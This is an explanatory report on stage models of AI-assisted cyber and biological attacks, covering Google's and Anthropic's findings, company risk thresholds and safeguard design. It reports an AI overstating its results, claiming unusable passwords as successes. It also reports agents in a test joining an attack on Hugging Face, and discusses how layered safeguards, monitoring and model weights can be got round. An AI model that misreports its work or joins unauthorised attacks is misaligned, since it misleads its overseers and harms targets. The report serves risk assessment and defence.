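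The human decisions took little time. In one example, the AI worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. At those ratios, one person could supervise between 6 and 120 operations at once. The main effect may therefore have been volume uplift. If people did 10 to 20 percent of the work and their time was the only limit, the same team could run five to ten times as many operations as before.

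Anthropic based its estimate that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work on the speed and number of requests it saw. It could see only the group's use of Claude, so any work that people did elsewhere would lower the AI's share. The report also gives no success rate for a comparable group without AI, so readers can't tell whether the AI made each attempt more likely to succeed.

The AI often overstated what it had found. It claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The retry formula assumes that an attacker tries again after each failure, but an attacker who mistakes a failure for a success won't. The operators' reviews could catch such errors before the next phase, but the AI's work had to wait for a person each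 time.

### Google's reports in 2026

Google's threat intelligence staff publish a regular report on how attackers use AI, and its four 2026 editions describe a quick change. In February, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that attackers were becoming more productive at the reconnaissance, social engineering and malware-writing stages. In May, Google described a shift towards using AI on an industrial scale. By September, attackers were using AI at several stages of an attack, according to a passage quoted in Gizmodo's *Silicon Valley's AI Agent Push Has Been Paying Off for Cybercriminals*.

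Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* reported in September that Google had still not seen anyone use a fully autonomous pipeline against real targets. But Google had investigated a criminal who took less than six hours to plan, build and run a campaign that stole thousands of passwords. The AI managed the search for vulnerable systems and fixed problems as they arose. Such an attacker can complete within hours the stages that a human team would work through one after another.

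In November, Google reported that attackers had automated the discovery and exploitation of software flaws "without a human in the loop for the first time". Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* explains that the evidence came from a server an attacker had left exposed. Software on the server studied new security updates for popular web applications, identified the flaws they fixed, and attacked systems that hadn't installed them. The server also held data stolen from victims, and a comment in one of its files described the project as a pilot.

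Google's finding covers only two stages of an attack, although the title of its *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026), a short summary that also promotes its security products, suggests more. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns*, the company expects sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks within three to six months of the report, so it didn't claim to have seen one. The same article says that freely available tools, built for testing a company's own security, can already plan and carry out work at stages from reconnaissance to the final objective.

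AI tools let attackers move faster but can make them easier to detect. Help Net Security reports that the tools leave recognisable traces in network traffic and code, though Google expects them to become stealthier. Under the retry formula, a higher risk of detection can outweigh a better chance of success on each try. Suppose a careful human intruder has a 50 percent chance of success on each try (p = 0.5) and a 20 percent chance that a failure ends the attack (d = 0.2). Over five stages, the intruder succeeds 40.2 percent of the time. A tool with p = 0.6 and d = 0.5 succeeds only 23.7 percent of the time.

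The tool may still do more damage, because it can attack more victims. If it handles ten targets in the time the human needs for one, its expected number of successes is 2.4, compared with 0.4 for the human. In a November 2026 warning quoted in ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026), the FBI said that one of these tools lets people with minimal technical skill run complex operations against many targets at once.

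Google's evidence is biased towards careless attackers because it comes partly from servers they forgot to protect and noisy intrusions that defenders noticed. Better-hidden operations may use AI differently. Much AI-written attack code doesn't work. After the makers of PHP, a programming language used on many websites, repaired two flaws in October, hundreds of faulty attack programs appeared online. Security staff had to check each one, so even failed attempts at a stage can take up defenders' time.

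### Many attempts at once

In July 2026, about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test joined an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, according to the AI evaluation organisation METR (August 2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*

When several agents work on the same stage, the attacker doesn't have to wait for one try to fail before starting the next. Whether this helps depends on how fast the defenders respond. Take five stages again, with p = 0.5 and d = 0.5, and give the attacker up to three tries at each:

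| How the attacker tries | Chance of passing one stage | Chance of passing five stages |
|---|---|---|
| Once | 50.0% | 3.1% |
| Up to three times in turn, stopping after a success | 65.6% | 12.2% |
| Three times at once, and defenders respond before the next stage | 40.6% | 1.1% |
| Three times at once, and defenders respond only after the attack is over | 87.5% | 51.3% |

In the third row, the attacker needs at least one success and no failure that gives the attack away. Each try has a 0.75 probability of not giving the attack away, which includes a 0.25 probability of failing harmlessly. The chance of passing the stage is therefore 0.75³ − 0.25³, or 40.6 percent. This is lower than the chance with a single try, because an extra try can give the attack away even if another succeeds. In the last row, the alarms come too late to matter, and the attacker fails a stage only if all three tries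 fail.

Parallel tries therefore help a fast attack most when people have to read the alarms. If the defenders' software can cut off an intruder within seconds, the attacker is better off working quietly. The table also assumes that the three tries are independent, which is doubtful if all the agents run on the same AI system and make the same mistakes.

Attacking different companies at once increases the number of attempts, unless an alarm at one leads others to protect themselves. It doesn't increase the chance of success at any one company. The cost of AI also limits how many agents an attacker can run. In September, Google called this cost one of the main barriers, and some attackers get around it by stealing access. Stolen access sells for $0.10 to $25 per million tokens, according to a November article in Help Net Security. At those prices, a run of 100 million tokens, the largest budget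 in AISI's published tests of its range, would cost $10 to $2,500.

### Loops and outsourced steps in biology

Attackers who work with biological agents also repeat stages, as in the design, build, test and learn cycle that Li and colleagues describe. Suppose a round of that cycle takes eight weeks, one for design and seven for laboratory work, and each round has a 10 percent chance of producing something that works. Six rounds fit into a year, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47 percent. If an AI system eliminated the design work, seven rounds would fit into the year, and the chance would rise to 52 percent. It would rise much more, to 74 percent, if the AI instead improved the designs so that each of the six rounds had a 20 percent chance of success.

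Laboratory work can't be compressed as much as software work. Cells grow at their own pace, deliveries take days, and a test of how something changes over two weeks takes two weeks. If AI speeds up only the one week of design in an eight-week cycle, it can shorten the cycle by at most an eighth. AI can save some laboratory time, as it did for cell culture in the trial by Hong and colleagues. But a failed experiment still takes days or weeks to repeat, while an intruder's software can repeat a failed step within seconds.

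A team can make up for slow rounds by testing several designs at once, provided it has the space, equipment and trained people. These are what a small group is most likely to lack, and an AI system that only gives advice doesn't supply them. Automated laboratories could ease this limit, though the cells would still need time to grow.

An attacker might also pay someone else to carry out a stage, much like buying a password. Success then depends on money and on whether the supplier becomes suspicious, rather than on the attacker's skill. Using a novice's failure rate from a laboratory trial would underestimate the chance of passing that stage, but setting the chance to 1 would ignore the supplier's checks. An analyst also has to account for the records an order leaves behind, which investigators can use long after delivery.

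An attacker who outsources a step can prepare for the next one while waiting for a delivery, so the attack takes less time than the sum of its stages. But the attacker may carry a supplier's mistake into later stages and discover it only after spending weeks on material that could never have worked.

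## Choosing safeguards and risk thresholds from a stage model

AI companies use stage models to decide when a system needs extra safeguards and which kinds of help those safeguards should prevent. In its report on cyber risks, the Frontier Model Forum advises companies to start from the worst outcomes, such as a destructive attack on critical infrastructure, and to write a scenario for each one that specifies the attacker, the techniques, the stages of the kill chain and the damage. The company then identifies the stages that hold this attacker back and concentrates on keeping its system from helping with them.

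Different attackers have different bottlenecks. A gang that can't write malware needs help with weaponization, while a state's hacking unit may have plenty of malware and worry mostly about being detected. The Forum notes that a bottleneck may occur at any stage, and it wants companies to revise their scenarios as attackers change their methods.

The scenarios also guide testing. The Forum suggests comparing a system with other available tools on five tasks: planning an attack, finding an unknown software flaw, writing complex malware, gaining higher privileges, and attacking a well-defended target unaided. The first four are parts of an attack, while the fifth is a complete attack. The Forum doubts that any single test is enough to determine whether a system is too dangerous to release without safeguards, and it says nobody yet knows which combination of tests would be.

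### How companies word their thresholds

A threshold is a level of ability or risk at which a company promises to add safeguards or hold a system back. The High and Critical levels come from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The table paraphrases the wording that Anterola and colleagues compared in July 2026.

| Company and date of policy | Cyberattacks | Biological and chemical weapons |
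|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (April 2025) | High: removes bottlenecks to scaling operations, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | High: gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools of 2021. Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering cycle without people |
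| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Gives enough uplift in high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | Gives attackers with low to medium resources uplift that adds expected harm on a severe scale |
| Anthropic (April 2026) | None | Known weapons: significantly helps people with basic technical training to make or obtain them and deploy them. Novel weapons: significantly helps stronger groups to do so, with potential damage far beyond COVID-19 |

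A system can reach OpenAI's High level for cyberattacks by meeting either of two conditions. One concerns the whole attack and the other only finding and exploiting flaws, so skill at one or two stages can be enough. The gang in SaferAI's ransomware model already gets in 60 percent of the time, so perfect help with that stage would raise its success rate by at most two-thirds. The greater danger may be an increase in the number of attempts, which is what "scaling" refers to in OpenAI's definition.

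The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the High level requires "automating", since AI could greatly strengthen human attackers long before it automates their work. The objection depends on how one reads the definition. OpenAI lists automation as one way of removing bottlenecks, so a strict reader could also count large help to human attackers as High.

Google DeepMind's threshold describes in words the product of attempts, chance of success and damage, so a system could cross it just by letting attackers make many more attempts. The risk is also measured against a world without generative AI, while OpenAI's cyber levels have no stated baseline. But Google DeepMind's threshold has no figure for "severe", and a system could reach OpenAI's High level without crossing it.

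Anthropic's categories cover more of the chain than OpenAI's High level for biology. OpenAI's condition covers only creating the threat, while Anthropic's also includes deployment, so an attacker who could make a weapon but not release it would meet only OpenAI's. Anthropic's policy doesn't specify in advance which test results would count. According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic has conceded that on a literal reading many systems already give "significant help" with novel weapons, and that this reading misses the risk it has in mind. Significant help at one stage can barely change the chance that the whole attack succeeds.

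Anthropic listed cyber operations as a category for which it had not yet set a threshold, then dropped the category in February 2026. The Forum's table of thresholds still includes it.

OpenAI's wording may also change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August 2026 that the company was rewriting the framework, but OpenAI still applied the existing levels to GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out Critical abilities, and concluded on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, that Astra had them. A company that acts when it can't rule out a level treats missing evidence about a stage as a reason for caution.

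Published wording can also have legal force. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which partly overlaps with the other document, serves as the framework that California's law on advanced AI requires. Anterola and colleagues point out that the law penalises a company for breaking its own framework, not for falling short of a common standard.

### A common floor

In April 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High, added safeguards and started an access programme for approved users. Claude Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 on AISI's 32-step range, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold. Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum that would have applied to both companies and left each free to set stricter rules.

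The floor has several levels. A system reaches the lowest when its rate of completing the whole range is distinguishable from zero. The testers fix in advance the number of runs, the software through which the system acts, and a budget of 100 million tokens per run. Without a fixed budget, a company could make a system look safe by giving it fewer tokens.

The researchers chose this point because no system had completed the range before 2026, so the first completion marks a change in ability. They also think a yes-or-no condition is harder to dispute than a cut-off such as 5 percent, which someone would have to defend. The trigger doesn't depend on their damage estimates, and the sevenfold gap between their stage estimates and the range result doesn't affect it because it relies only on complete runs.

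The completion rate is reported as a 95 percent interval to show how uncertain an estimate from ten runs is. For 2 completions in 10 runs, the interval runs from about 3 to 56 percent. The floor applies when the lower end is above zero, so one lucky run can still trigger it. A system that has completed the range once can't have a completion rate of zero, and 1 completion in 10 runs puts the lower end at 0.25 percent.

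The rule therefore amounts to "at least one completion", which is easier to meet with more runs. A system with a true rate of 5 percent would have a 40 percent chance of reaching the floor in 10 runs and a 92 percent chance in 50. Testers could instead require the lower end to exceed 5 percent, which takes 3 completions in 10 runs. GPT-5.5 completed 2 of 10 runs in OpenAI's test and would have fallen short, while the first version of Claude Mythos Preview completed 3 of 10 and would have reached the floor. Because the two results differ by only one completion, the developers could dispute the 5 percent cut-off, which Anterola and colleagues wanted to avoid.

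The higher steps are finding software flaws without human help and completing a whole intrusion against a well-defended target. Anterola and colleagues think AI has reached the first of these for open-source software, where one group's AI agents found 203 previously unknown flaws. The leading systems passed the lowest step in spring 2026, so the open question for their developers is what the higher steps should require.

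OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026) proposes a different common measure. It favours thresholds based mainly on perplexity, which measures how well a language model predicts text, alongside other tests. Perplexity is easier to compare across companies than performance in an attack on a simulated network. But two systems with the same perplexity may differ in how well they break into computers, so a perplexity threshold can't replace a test of the whole attack chain.

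### Why biology has no number yet

Anterola and colleagues applied their method to biological weapons and concluded that the evidence was too limited to set a floor. Biological attacks are too rare to check estimates against, and no test combines coverage of the whole chain with room for higher scores and openness to outside checking. Scores on some planning tests have already reached the ceiling, and there is no agreed test for formulation or delivery.

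The researchers instead describe what a floor would need. Experts would estimate the uplift at each stage, with a range, and a computer would combine the estimates. The floor would apply if the 90th percentile of uplift for the whole attack exceeded a set ratio, such as 2. The uplift would have to come from acquisition, formulation and delivery, because gains in planning make little difference while those stages remain hard.

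Under this rule, a one-in-ten chance that AI more than doubles the attacker's odds of success would trigger the floor. The rule is cautious, but it also means that weak evidence alone can be enough. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial produced an estimated gain of 1.32 for the three core tasks, with an interval reaching 2.35. The estimate's 90th percentile would be roughly 1.9, close to the trigger of 2, although the AI group completed the tasks no more often than the internet group.

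In Anthropic's trials, people with Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high on written protocols as people without it. With Claude Opus 4.5 the ratio was 1.97, just under the company's preset signal of 2. Anthropic then judged Claude Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small and the published ratios have no uncertainty intervals, so both the rise and the fall may be noise.

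### Guarding one stage

A defender can protect a single stage, for instance by having suppliers screen DNA orders or by detecting intruders inside a network. Such a safeguard works whichever AI system the attacker uses, and also against attackers who use no AI. If every attempt must pass that stage once, halving the chance of getting through it halves the chance that the whole attack succeeds. The 2011 claim that one mitigation breaks the chain relies on this reasoning.

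The benefit shrinks when the same attackers do well at every stage. In the earlier example, 20 experts and 80 novices face two stages, and 17 of them complete the attack. Adding a guard that experts get past 90 percent of the time and novices 10 percent stops 74 of the 100 attackers, but the number who complete the attack falls by only 14 percent, from 17 to about 14.7. Most of the people the guard stopped would have failed anyway, so the number of blocked attempts is a poor measure of the harm prevented.

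Retries make a safeguard less effective. Suppose an attacker has a 90 percent chance of passing each of five stages, and a safeguard lowers that chance to 45 percent at one stage. If the attacker gets only one attempt, the probability that the whole attack succeeds falls from 59.0 to 29.5 percent. If the attacker can retry the guarded stage, and each failure there has a 20 percent chance of ending the attack, the retry formula gives a smaller drop, from 64.2 to 52.7 percent. If the safeguard also raised the chance that a failure ends the attack to 60 percent, the probability of success would fall to 37.9 percent. A supplier may raise that chance by reporting suspicious orders as well as refusing them, since a report may end the plot while a refusal alone blocks only one attempt.

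### Limiting the assistant

Safeguards on the assistant itself, such as refusals, filters, monitoring and customer checks, act at every stage where the attacker uses it, so small reductions compound. If safeguards lower the attacker's chance of success from 90 to 60 percent at each of five stages, the chance that the whole attack succeeds falls from 59.0 to 7.8 percent. If they do so at only one stage, it falls to 39.4 percent.

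Safeguards that block an AI assistant's help at every stage do less against attackers who hardly need it. An attacker who passes each of five stages 80 percent of the time unaided still completes the attack 32.8 percent of the time. If the safeguards fail, the attacker regains help at every stage at once.

Anterola and colleagues estimate how much of this risk would remain under different forms of access. They multiply the share of attackers who get access by the share of the system's ability they can still use, the volume of work they can do, and the chance that monitoring misses them. Then they add leakage, such as theft of the model, which bypasses all the other safeguards. Their formula is a stage model of the attacker's path to the assistant. Improving the other safeguards can't reduce the risk below the amount due to leakage.

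One estimate is that offering a system as capable as Claude Mythos Preview to the general public would add about $68 billion of cyber damage a year. To bring that under $1 billion, safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5 percent of its level under public access. This target ranges from about 0.7 to 7 percent, depending on how much damage is assumed to occur without AI. The $1 billion threshold comes from California's law, where it refers to a single incident rather than a yearly total, and the other inputs are largely assumptions.

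They assume that restricting access to approved customers leaves 0.1 percent of the exposure for amateurs but 9 percent for state hacking units, which can pose as legitimate firms. This difference matters because safeguards, like stages, are rarely independent. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several layers of protection, so that others can help if one fails. Suppose there are two layers and 100 attackers. Ten are skilled enough to get past each layer 80 percent of the time, and the other 90 get past each layer 2 percent of the time. On average, each layer lets through 9.8 percent of attackers. Multiplying the two averages gives about 1 percent, which would meet the target of 1.5 percent, but 6.4 percent of attackers actually get past both layers.

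A filter that judges each request separately also checks only one stage at a time. Monitoring an account over weeks can reveal a sequence of requests that together make up an attack, though the Forum warns that this monitoring may flag legitimate security research and intrude on users' privacy.

### Displacement

Attackers respond to safeguards, and Rodriguez and colleagues expect them to adapt as AI changes the cost of each phase, so a plan built around today's bottleneck goes out of date. In their estimates, weaponization is the most expensive phase. If AI reduced its cost to zero, reconnaissance would account for about 30 percent of the remaining cost and actions on objectives for 27 percent. Defenders who had worked only on weaponization would have neglected these new bottlenecks.

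Attackers can also switch routes. Suppose they know that one route succeeds 30 percent of the time and another 20 percent. A safeguard that cuts the better route to 3 percent sends them to the other one, so their success rate falls by a third instead of nine-tenths. If AI has already raised the weaker route to 28 percent, the safeguard lowers their success rate by only 7 percent. Guarding one route can reduce attackers' success rate by at most the gap between that route and the next best, and AI can close that gap. In biology, Anterola and colleagues treat acquisition and delivery as stages with several possible routes, so screening DNA orders protects less than it would if the stages formed a simple chain.

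Attackers restricted by one company's assistant can switch to another company's. If the second assistant is just as capable and has no safeguards, the first company's limits do nothing to stop them. Google DeepMind acknowledges in its framework that its protections reduce the risk to society only if other developers provide similar ones. This is the main argument for minimum safeguards that apply to all developers.

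Openly released models are the hardest to safeguard. Anyone can download their weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and the developer then cannot refuse requests or close accounts. The Forum notes that further training can undo a model's safety training. According to the forum post on OpenAI's framework, small-scale misuse of a hosted system should come to light before large-scale misuse, so the company can withdraw the system in time, but nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. Anterola and colleagues assume that open release doubles the exposure of public access, but have no measurement to support that figure.

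Guards at individual stages still work against attackers who use an open model, and defenders can use the same model to find and repair flaws. But a test with a fixed token budget suits open models poorly, because a company that hosts a model can cap each customer's use, while someone who has downloaded one can run it for as long as they can pay for the computing. A model that stays below the common floor at 100 million tokens might therefore finish the range for an attacker with a larger budget.
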